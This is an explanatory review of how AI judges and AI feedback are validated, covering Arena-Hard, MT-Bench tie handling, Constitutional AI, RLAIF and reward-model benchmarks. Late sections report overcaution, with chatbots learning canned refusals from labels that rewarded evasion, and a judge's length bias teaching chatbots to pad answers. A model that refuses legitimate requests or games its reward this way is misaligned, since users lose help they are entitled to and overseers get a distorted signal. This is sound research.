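In the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, a language model does the automatic scoring that BLEU did for machine translation. The benchmark has 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. An AI judge, originally GPT-4-Turbo, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and these comparisons determine the ranking. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced Arena-Hard and reported 89.1% agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking.

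This percentage is an average of scores for pairs of models, not an ordinary agreement rate. LMSYS calculated a 95% confidence interval for every model's score, both on Arena-Hard and on Chatbot Arena. A benchmark can confidently separate two models if their intervals don't overlap. Only pairs that Chatbot Arena's votes could separate counted. Each pair scored +1 if Arena-Hard separated it in the same order, −1 if it did so in the opposite order, and 0 if it couldn't separate the pair.

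The comparison used 20 models, which form 190 pairs. The votes could separate 85.8% of those pairs, so the measure left out the 27 closest ones. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, later reported 90.9% agreement for the same number of models. Their paper describes a stricter calculation, which averages over all pairs and scores a pair 0 if either the votes or the benchmark can't separate it. No benchmark could score above 85.8% that way, so the 90.9% fits only the original definition. Counting the omitted pairs as 0 would reduce it to about 78% (0.909 × 0.858).

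The measure does penalise a benchmark for leaving pairs unseparated, which greatly lowered the score of MT-Bench, an older set of questions also scored by an AI judge. MT-Bench separated only 43 of the 190 pairs and scored 26.1%. If it had put all 43 in the same order as the voters, its score would have been about 26%, so it probably made almost no reversals. If LMSYS had also dropped the pairs that the benchmark couldn't separate, MT-Bench would have had nearly 100% agreement, at a coverage of less than a quarter.

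The measure does not penalise false confidence about close models. Arena-Hard separated 166 pairs and the votes separated 163, so Arena-Hard must have separated at least three pairs that the votes did not. LMSYS also reported the Brier score, which covers every pair and penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and Arena-Hard's 0.07 was only slightly better than MT-Bench's 0.09.

The choice of models also affects the figure. The 20 models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo, which scored 82.6 out of 100 on Arena-Hard, to Vicuna-33B, at 8.6. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) ranked a different set of ten models and found 75.5% agreement between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena. The lower figure isn't explained by a difference in how many pairs were left out, because the votes were enough to separate every pair in that set.

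### Stable rankings from inconsistent verdicts

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) criticises a different part of Arena-Hard. The researchers asked four AI judges to rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. If the judges were following these criteria, the five ratings should largely predict the verdict. The ratings left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without step-by-step reasoning. After the verdicts were converted into a ranking, almost none of the variation remained unexplained (R² = 0.998). The researchers conclude that the ranking step hides the judges' uncertainty.

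Some of that unexplained variation may be legitimate, since a judge could give correctness more weight for a mathematics question than for a poem. Averaging over 500 prompts would smooth out random errors under almost any ranking method, as it does for translation metrics. The four judges were also weaker than today's best models. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat 90.9% agreement on rankings as 90.9% agreement on individual answers, the figure that matters when an AI judge has to approve or reject a single reply.

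Newer models have made close comparisons more common. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine AI judges score 42 systems built from 14 models on a scale from 0 to 5. On Arena-Hard's prompts, differences between systems accounted for 19.2% of the variation in scores. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four prompt sets. Judges did much better when they compared two answers directly, as Arena-Hard's judges do. A single judge was then enough to rank even current models consistently. This result concerns consistency between AI judges, and people might rank the models differently.

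### When the wide-range figure is the right one

LMSYS argue that developers mostly use benchmarks to select models, as a cheap way to predict what a large human evaluation would find. On this view, a benchmark should give confident rankings of models that clearly differ and uncertain rankings of models that don't. A company choosing among ten translation services, several of them poor, mainly needs a metric that gives the poor ones low scores. The correlation across all ten measures this, and removing the outliers would discard the most relevant evidence. A metric can also fail this test. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a bad system, and its correlation with human judgments across all 12 systems was −0.77.

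That defence doesn't cover a developer comparing two versions of one model. Li and colleagues say a benchmark should be able to separate, for example, checkpoints from a single training run, which are copies of a model saved at different stages. The developer needs the agreement rate on close pairs, which Zheng and colleagues found to be much lower for chatbots. Many published comparisons involve close pairs. Anand collected 53 published win-rate comparisons between models, and in 70% of them the claimed improvement was smaller than the benchmark could reliably detect.

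## MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena: what happens when ties are dropped

The often-repeated claim that AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from Zheng and colleagues. It refers to verdicts on individual pairs of answers, not to rankings of whole models. It also excludes about a third of the votes, those on which the person or the AI judge did not name a clear winner. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time.

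### How Zheng and colleagues collected the votes

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the chatbot must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions. They ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training in following instructions.

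The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions. For each question, participants read two anonymous answers, voted for one or called a tie, and then did the same for the follow-up question. This produced about 3,000 votes. The researchers told participants to use the tie button "sparsely" and let them skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, so some of the hardest comparisons never entered the data.

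The researchers also drew 3,000 votes at random from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask their own questions. These votes came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered a wider range of models.

### Two ways of counting the same votes

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement under two setups. S1 includes every vote and counts it as a tie when GPT-4's preference changed with the order, so GPT-4 and a person agree if they choose the same winner or if both verdicts are ties. S2 includes only the cases in which GPT-4 and the person each chose a winner.

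On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and people agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes with ties included (S1) and on 85% of 859 votes with ties dropped (S2). Two people judging the same pair of answers agreed in 63% of 721 cases under S1 and 81% of 479 under S2.

These counts give a rough agreement rate for the votes that S2 dropped. GPT-4 and people agreed on about 886 of all 1,343 votes (66%) and about 730 of the 859 that S2 kept (85%). They therefore agreed on about 156 of the 484 dropped votes, or 32%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true rate could be between 30% and 35%.

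Every dropped vote had a tie on at least one side, so the two could agree only by both calling a tie. In the other 328 dropped votes, one named a winner and the other did not. The same calculation works for pairs of people:

| First-turn verdicts | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 730 (54%) | 388 (54%) |
| Both call a tie | 156 (12%) | 66 (9%) |
| One names a winner, the other calls a tie | 328 (24%) | 176 (24%) |
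| Opposite winners | 129 (10%) | 91 (13%) |
| Total | 1,343 | 721 |

Dropping ties removed 72% of the disagreements between GPT-4 and people (328 of 457) but only 18% of the agreements (156 of 886).

Part of the rise from 66% to 85% comes from having fewer options, which raises chance agreement from 33% to 50%. Correcting for this gives:

S1: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

S2: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

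If only the number of options had changed, the corrected figure would have stayed at 0.49 and the agreement rate would have risen to about 75%. So roughly 9 of the 19 points come from the change in the chance baseline, and the other 10 come from which votes S2 keeps. (Ties were less common than wins, but using their actual average rate of 24% only changes the S1 figure to 0.48.)

This doesn't prove that the dropped comparisons were harder. Two raters could have the same opinion of every answer but disagree about how much better one answer must be to win. All their disagreements would then involve ties, so dropping the ties would raise their agreement to 100%.

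### Different judges, nearly the same score

Zheng and colleagues tested several AI judges, and dropping ties hid most of the differences between them. Some judges compared two answers directly. GPT-4 also scored answers one at a time, and the higher score counted as a win.

| Votes | Judge | Agreement, all votes | Agreement without ties | Share of votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | GPT-4, comparing | 66% | 85% | 64% |
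| MT-Bench, first turn | GPT-4, scoring | 60% | 85% | 58% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Claude, comparing | 54% | 85% | 48% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4, comparing | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4, scoring | 60% | 85% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5, comparing | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Chatbot Arena | Claude, comparing | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Dropping ties eliminated a 12-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude on MT-Bench and shrank an 11-point gap to 3 points on Chatbot Arena. All the Arena judges were compared against essentially the same human votes, so the differences in coverage come from the judges. GPT-4 picked the voter's winner in about 55% of all Arena votes, and Claude in about 40%.

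Claude lost so many votes largely because of position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. When the researchers showed it pairs of very similar answers, Claude chose the first one 75% of the time, and its verdict stayed the same in both orders for only 24% of pairs, compared with 65% for GPT-4. S1 treats a reversed verdict as a tie, which counts against the judge unless the person also called a tie, while S2 drops the comparison. Under S2, a judge that always chose the first answer unless it was gibberish would be scored only on comparisons that included a gibberish answer, and could reach close to 100% agreement.

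Zheng and colleagues noted that the judges had similar agreement once ties were dropped but that GPT-4 produced many more decisive votes, which they linked to its weaker position bias. A reader who saw only the S2 figures could easily choose the wrong judge. The researchers also trained Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 20,000 Arena votes to see whether it could replace expensive judges. It matched voters 85.5% of the time without ties, less than 2 points behind GPT-4, but 56.8% of the time with ties, 7 points behind.

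The judging format also affects the number of ties, because a judge that scores answers one at a time often gives both the same score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both formats on identical pairs. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.9% for direct comparison. If ties were dropped, the agreement figure for separate scoring would cover about 40% of the pairs, and the figure for direct comparison would cover about 96%.

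### Which comparisons end in a tie

GPT-4 reversed its verdicts much more often when the two chatbots were close in ability. Its verdict held in both orders for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the far weaker LLaMA-13B, but for only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude. Before dropping any human ties, S2 therefore excludes about a third of the verdicts on the close pair and about 1% of those on the lopsided one. The share excluded also depends on the subject. Verdicts held in both orders for 86% of mathematics and coding comparisons, but for only 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities.

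A stable verdict can still be incorrect. Zheng and colleagues point out that judges were often wrong about mathematics and coding despite being confident.

Dropping ties still leaves many close comparisons. The rise in agreement described earlier, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for unevenly matched ones, is based only on non-tied votes. For the closest models, 70% agreement becomes 0.40 after correction for chance, and including ties would probably lower it further.

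*ReFigBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when an AI judge scored attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Across 2,990 votes in which a person had a clear preference, the judge agreed 72.4% of the time. Agreement was 46.7%, no better than chance, when the judge's two scores differed by less than 2 points, and rose to 87.0% when they differed by 10 points or more.

People's ties also seem to cluster in close contests. Lee (2026) examined pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% where the models were nearly equal. Lee therefore describes results without ties as a best case. For a pair of models more closely matched than about 90% of the other pairs, reliably detecting the difference took 186 votes when ties were dropped and 300 when each tie counted as half a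 vote for each side.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three sets of Arena votes, in which 30–40% of contests ended in a draw, and reached a different conclusion. The gap between two models' ratings barely affected how often they drew. Contests on questions that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy were 37% more likely to end in a draw, and those on questions it rated as highly objective were 35% more likely to. Leaving draws out of the rating calculation slightly improved its predictions.

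These findings are compatible if people call ties for several reasons. Two chatbots may write equally good poems, or they may both correctly name the capital of France. The question about France is easy, and a tie is clearly the right verdict. Dropping that tie removes an easy test of whether the judge can recognise equally good answers.

Some AI judges are bad at recognising ties. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 single-turn contests from Search Arena, a related site for chatbots that search the web. Voters called 20.5% of the contests ties and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25%. When GPT-4.1 and the voter both picked a winner, they picked the same one about 68% of the time (2,298 of 3,400 contests). If "both bad" counts as a tie, the paper's counts imply that they agreed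 in about 48% of all the contests.

### Does the claim of parity with people hold?

Zheng and colleagues published both setups side by side, with the number of votes behind each figure. They also applied the filter to the human baseline. Their main argument is that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so an inflated 85% matters less if the 81% human baseline is inflated in the same way. In the abstract, however, they report "over 80% agreement" without mentioning ties.

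With ties included, GPT-4 still matched a randomly chosen person about as often as another person did, but both rates were well below 80%. On the first turn, GPT-4's agreement was 66% and the human figure was 63%. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 66% for GPT-4 and 67% for humans. With samples of this size, either difference could easily be chance.

However, S2 removed more of GPT-4's unreliable verdicts than people's. It kept GPT-4's vote only if GPT-4 gave the same verdict with the answers in both orders. People judged each pair once, so a person's vote stayed in even if they would have changed their mind on seeing the answers in the other order.

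An AI judge can also beat the rate at which people agree with each other by predicting the popular choice, without being more perceptive than they are. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, a rate of 33%, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, a rate of 67%.

Zheng and colleagues calculated a tougher benchmark, the rate at which the majority vote matches an individual's vote, which is the highest agreement a judge could reach. On the first turn, this ceiling was 81% with ties and 90% without them. GPT-4 was 15 points below it when every vote counted and only 5 points below it without ties (S2). The ceiling is somewhat too high because each person's own vote helps decide the majority, but dropping ties still hides much of GPT-4's shortfall.

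In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) reanalysed 761 MT-Bench comparisons that had at least two human votes, keeping the ties. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa, and ranked a tie between a win for one answer and a win for the other. Alpha was 0.478 among people, 0.396 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.426 between Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, and people. By this measure, people agreed with one another more than either model agreed with them, but all three values were well below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement.

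These figures leave out some evidence in GPT-4's favour. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreements were probably human oversights. But people did not see an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict, so the 34% may partly reflect how persuasive GPT-4 was.

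### Other rules for ties

Some researchers keep ties but count them as agreement. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 which of two artificial job interviews seemed less likely to be AI-generated. In one of six comparisons between generation methods, the two judges gave the same verdict 30.5% of the time. When a tie by either judge counted as agreement with any verdict, the figure rose to 86.5%. This was the largest increase of the six, and the smallest was from 76.5% to 99%.

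Under this rule, only opposite winners count as disagreement, so a judge that always called a tie would agree perfectly with every other judge. Two judges choosing at random among the three options would agree 78% of the time. If De Baer and colleagues had dropped the ties instead, agreement in the first comparison could not have exceeded 69%. Their study had no human reference, so even the stricter figures measure only how often two AI judges agree with each other.

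The reconstructed MT-Bench votes show how much the choice of rule matters. All four figures below describe the same verdicts by GPT-4 and people, and the last two columns assume three equally likely options:

| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Agreement from random guessing | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third option (S1) | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| A tie against a winner earns half a match | 78% | 56% | 0.51 |
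| Drop the vote if either side calls a tie (S2) | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| A tie agrees with anything | 90% | 78% | 0.57 |

Counting ties as agreement gives the highest raw figure, but dropping them, as S2 does, gives the highest figure after correction for chance. S2 could therefore mislead even readers who distrust raw percentages. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight AI judges on chatbot answers containing advertising, also found that differences in how often judges call ties affect both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

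Studies also use similar names for different rules. The documentation for the software library LlamaIndex, *Benchmarking LLM Evaluators On The MT-Bench Human Judgement LabelledPairwiseEvaluatorDataset*, defines an "agreement rate with ties" that leaves out every comparison on which the judge reversed its verdict. S1 counts those comparisons as ties, so the two figures aren't comparable. The 2026 retest by Norman and colleagues keeps votes on which only the judge called a tie, whereas S2 drops them.

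Unrelated work also uses Zheng's human figures for comparison. *MindTailor* (2026), which presents a system for writing emotional-support messages, reports that pairs of AI judges agreed 66–76% of the time with ties and 82–91% without them. Reporting both rates is good practice, but the paper compares them with the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench, which come from different questions, much weaker chatbots and human rather than AI raters. The MT-Bench figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people would agree on emotional-support messages.

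Dropping ties is reasonable when the undecided comparisons don't affect the decision. A developer who wants to rank six chatbots needs the judge to favour the better ones overall, and GPT-4's win rates for the six MT-Bench models closely followed those from human judges. Dropping ties is also reasonable if the undecided cases go to someone else, as with judges that abstain by design, and the developer reports how many there are.

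Dropping ties is harder to defend when the judge has to settle every case. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), AI judges chose the more relevant of two passages for a search query. One judge, Gemma, was right on 50.35% of pairs, wrong on 5.92%, and undecided on 43.72% because its preference changed with the order of the passages. Without the undecided pairs, its accuracy was 89.47%. If a search company needed a choice for every pair and tossed a coin whenever Gemma was undecided, it could expect to be right about 72% of the time.

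## AI feedback for training: how it was validated and where it was weak

An AI judge also has to decide every case when developers use its verdicts, called AI feedback, to train another model. Developers use AI feedback in place of human ratings, which cost far more. If a judge keeps making the same mistake, a benchmark it scores will have the wrong ranking, while a model trained on its verdicts will learn whatever behavior the mistake rewards.

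### How verdicts become rewards

The method began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless. They collected two chatbot responses to each of a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. A second model, called the feedback model, received both responses and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the response that a wise and ethical person would more likely give. The researchers wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each pair. They recorded the probability that the feedback model assigned to each response.

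This produced 182,831 labelled pairs for harmlessness, which the researchers mixed with 135,296 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness. They used the mixture to train a preference model, more often called a reward model, which gives any response a single score. They then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses.

If *p* is the probability that the first response is better, training pushes the gap between the two scores towards:

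gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 60% gives a gap of 0.4, 90% gives 2.2, and an even split gives no gap. Random errors therefore shrink the gaps without reversing them. If a judge picks the worse response in a random 20% of pairs, the better one is still 1.4 ahead. Position bias has the same effect when the order is random, because every kind of response appears first half the time. But a preference for length biases the scores. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, the reward model learns to add about 0.4 for length, and reinforcement learning then teaches the chatbot to pad its answers.

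When Bai and colleagues trained their chatbot for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct reward, in which an AI judge scores each response while the chatbot is training, for example from 1 to 10. Others give the judge a rubric, a list of requirements to check one by one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the AI verdict in these methods as a substitute for the probability that a person would prefer one response over another. Bias or overconfidence in the judge can then distort what the chatbot learns to aim for.

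### The test items in *Constitutional AI*

Bai and colleagues first checked whether language models could pick the better of two responses in 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first 221 came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Askell and colleagues wrote these items themselves, about fifty for each of the three qualities and a further group labelled "other". (The documentation of MERA, a benchmark that uses a Russian translation of 178 of them, describes the originals as crowdsourced.)

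By 2022, models were choosing correctly on well over 90% of the 221 older items. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness, including some in which the correct choice is a harmless and helpful reply, not an evasive one. They plot accuracy on all 438 items but don't give the numbers in the text. They expected from the trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

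Adding harder items is the opposite of filtering to easy cases. But the researchers wrote every conversation and also decided which response was better, presumably with the answer in mind from the start, so the set can contain many hard items but very few ambiguous ones. Accuracy on it measures agreement with the researchers, and other people might have ranked some pairs differently.

A second test in the paper did filter out unclear cases. It used conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The crowdworker and an independent reviewer each rated the harm on a five-point scale, and the researchers kept only the 254 conversations that both had scored at an extreme. The resulting sample is like that of a medical study made up of very ill patients and healthy volunteers.

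Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), reused the 438 comparisons and added 500 more about harmlessness. It included a comparison only if four crowdworkers all chose the same response, to make the labels more reliable. If a share *q* of all crowdworkers would choose the first response, four of them will be unanimous with probability:

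q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴

An item has an 81% chance of passing the filter when 95% of crowdworkers would give the same answer, but a 12.5% chance when they are evenly divided. If a pool contained equal numbers of both kinds, 87% of the items in the finished test would be the clear kind.

The training pairs were probably less clear than any of these test items, because both responses in a pair came from the same model, and AI judges and people agree least when the compared systems are closely matched. The best evidence that the feedback worked came later, when crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots and judged those trained with AI feedback to be significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback.

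### The confidence filter in RLAIF

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It measured "AI labeler alignment", the share of pairs in which the AI judge gave the higher probability to the response a person had preferred. The researchers showed the judge, PaLM 2 Large, each pair in both orders and averaged the two results. The alignment figure therefore includes pairs on which the judge's preference changed with the order. The 85% agreement that Zheng and colleagues reported without ties excludes such pairs.

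With the best instructions for each task, alignment was 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The researchers excluded weak preferences only for summaries, where they followed an earlier study and kept only pairs that people had rated 1, 2, 8 or 9 for confidence. The lack of this filter may explain part of the lower figures for helpfulness and harmlessness, but those tasks also differ from summarizing in other ways.

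Lee and colleagues applied this filter when they tested the AI judge, but they trained the reward model on the judge's labels for the full training set. The 78.0% therefore excludes the kind of pairs the judge probably labeled least reliably, even though the reward model learned from its labels on such pairs. Lee and colleagues also compare the 78.0% with an earlier estimate that people agreed on 73–77% of pairs in the same dataset. If that estimate includes weakly preferred pairs, the comparison is biased in the AI judge's favor.

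Even so, the feedback worked about as well as human labels. People preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback over those from a baseline fine-tuned only on example summaries 71% of the time, compared with 73% for human feedback. In direct comparisons between the two feedback-trained models, people chose each half the time. In dialogue, they rated 88% of responses harmless after training with AI feedback and 76% after training with human feedback. A judge can evidently disagree with about three in ten human labels and still train a good model, partly because human labels contain errors too.

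These results are averages over many prompts, so a fault that affects only one kind of request could go unnoticed. Lee and colleagues warn that training may pass on and amplify the judge's biases, and they recommend human experts as the standard for medicine, law and employment.

### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is more informative because it reports the accuracy of its safety and helpfulness reward models separately for each grade of preference. Annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Accuracy was highest for "significantly better" pairs and fell with each lower grade as the responses became more alike. These reward models learned from human labels, so the decline isn't unique to AI feedback.

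*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) sorts its results by how many of five people gave the same label. The AI judge answered either with one of two options or on a rating scale:

| Human labels | Judge's agreement, two options | Judge's agreement, rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five agree | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four agree | 80% | 38% |
| All five agree | 93% | 63% |

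All five human judges agreed on only about 25% of the items. The published figures imply that overall agreement between the AI and the human judges was between 80% and 83% with two options, and between 41% and 44% on the rating scale. A study that kept only the unanimous items would have reported 93% and 63%.

Part of this decline comes from the human labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. Suppose each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability *a*. Two reports will match with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 68% when *a* is 80%. Even a judge that always picked the person's settled preference would then match only 80% of the recorded choices. "Slightly better" labels were especially inconsistent, so the researchers tested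 their models only on "much better" pairs. Those pairs have cleaner labels, but results on them don't show how the models handle slight preferences.

Newer judges have not clearly narrowed the gap. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 compared responses against written principles, much as the feedback model did in *Constitutional AI*. Excluding items with no single most common human choice, it matched the most common choice on 73–79% of items, depending on the dataset, with margins of error between 10 and 16 points. People often disagreed with each other too. On the finance questions, a person matched the most common choice of the others only 52% of the time, compared with 75% for Claude.

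*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar figure for GPT-5-Thinking, which agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of 100 samples (a kappa of 0.44).

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, which left mostly questions of taste and judgment and probably lowered agreement. Three AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. The judges may therefore share preferences that people don't have, and a majority vote among them would not remove those preferences from the training labels.

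None of these studies tests older and newer judges on the same pairs, sorted by strength of preference. Without such a test, agreement of about 75% could mean that judges have hardly improved or that recent studies use harder comparisons.

### When annotators prefer different responses

Averaging can make divided preferences look like weak ones. If two annotators strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other, the average is the same as if all four had no preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied such divided pairs in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four people, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. The public version of HelpSteer2 omitted samples with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained and released the missing annotations.

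People preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases in which every preference was slight. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was significantly preferred by at least one person. The researchers examined samples of the split pairs and found that most disagreements came from individual taste or an unclear request. Length contributed to about four in ten disagreements. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of those in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

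Zhang and colleagues then gave the pairs to an AI judge, using Arena-Hard's judging instructions, and counted how often it named a winner. They also trained reward models on the human labels and tested each on 500 new pairs. The last column below gives the average gap in score for one of these models, which predicted ratings from 1 to 5:

| Human votes | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 | Reward gap, HelpSteer2 |
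|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% | 1.57 |
| Mostly call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% | 0.86 |
| Split | 73.8% | 57.3% | 1.22 |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% | 1.34 |

The AI judge picked a winner about as often when people were strongly divided as when they agreed. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses was somewhat smaller when people were divided than when they agreed, but still well above the gap on ties. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn one side's preference almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

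The size of the gap between the two scores was not a useful sign of disagreement either. When one strongly split pair and one agreed pair were drawn at random, standard reward models gave the split pair the smaller gap only 40–49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, at up to 65%, and the best of them predicted which response people preferred about as accurately as the standard models. Developers could use such a model to find disputed pairs before training, although it would miss many.

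An AI judge's measured agreement with people can depend on which people it is compared with. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested newer judges on MultiPref pairs where the majority of experts disagreed with the majority of crowdworkers. Qwen3.6-35B agreed with the crowdworkers on 46.3% of these pairs, with the experts on 34.0% and with neither on 19.7%. Two other judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often, but by smaller margins. All these figures cover only pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first. A developer who validated one of these judges against crowdworkers would report a higher agreement rate than one who used experts.

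### Do near-ties matter in training?

A developer could reply that close pairs hardly matter. If two responses are equally good, the chatbot loses nothing by learning to write either one, and a verdict on the pair mostly adds noise. Several training experiments support this. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a very small language model labelled pairs to train a larger one. Trained on only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident, the larger model scored 70.0% on a measure based on a separate reward model, compared with 66.7% with all the pairs and 65.7% with human labels. Harmlessness also improved, from 67.4% with all the pairs to 72.3%.

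Other ways of emphasising clear pairs also help. *ResponseRank* (2025) used annotator agreement to measure how strong each preference was, which raised its reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.0 points. Kundu and colleagues trained better reward models when a small, partly trained chatbot wrote the responses, possibly because those responses differed more from each other.

These results are good reasons to drop close pairs from the training data. If a developer drops the same kind of pair from the validation sample, the agreement rate correctly describes the labels used in training. Developers can also keep close pairs but give them less influence by training on probabilities instead of all-or-nothing verdicts, which gave Bai and colleagues much better results. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it became overconfident, so they limited its probabilities to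 between 40% and 60%. This limit stops any pair from pushing the score gap beyond 0.4.

The defence assumes that a judge's errors on close pairs are random, but they were not random in the human feedback used to train Anthropic's earlier chatbot. Crowdworkers choosing the more harmless of two replies to a hostile prompt often rewarded evasion. A flat refusal and a thoughtful explanation of why the request is wrong may be equally harmless, so either choice seems acceptable in a single comparison. But because the choices consistently favoured evasion, the chatbot learned to give canned refusals to sensitive questions, sometimes for the rest of a conversation. For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told crowdworkers comparing the finished chatbots to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

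The defence also fails when people are split because they disagree about safety. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks what concepts the chatbot would put in a video game about overthrowing the US government. The chatbot refuses in one response and goes along with the request in the other. Someone who thinks the request is dangerous and someone who thinks it is harmless fiction each have a preference between these responses. A developer may also want a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever some users would object.

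On split pairs of this kind, the AI judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, and called the rest ties. Zhang and colleagues found a stronger preference for compliance in WildBench, a set of real user requests that an AI judge scores. They used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 of which involved a choice between complying and refusing. On those 21, WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time.

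Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks so that chatbots with a cautious policy don't lose points for their caution. This is reasonable for comparing general ability. But if the same judge supplies training labels for such prompts, the new model will learn to comply with them, and the developer won't see this in an agreement rate that excludes those prompts.

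## Benchmarks for AI judges that were rebuilt with harder items

Instead of collecting human ratings, developers can test a judge or reward model on a public benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. The scores depend heavily on which answers the benchmark's builders pair. Early benchmarks had many pairs with an obvious winner, and strong models soon scored above 95% on parts of them. Researchers responded by building benchmarks from harder pairs.

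### Pairs with an obvious winner

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response that people had checked. A reward model scores the two responses separately and passes the item if the better one scores higher. The researchers wanted checked pairs because people disagreed so often in older preference datasets that reward models' accuracy on them seemed to stop at 60–70%.

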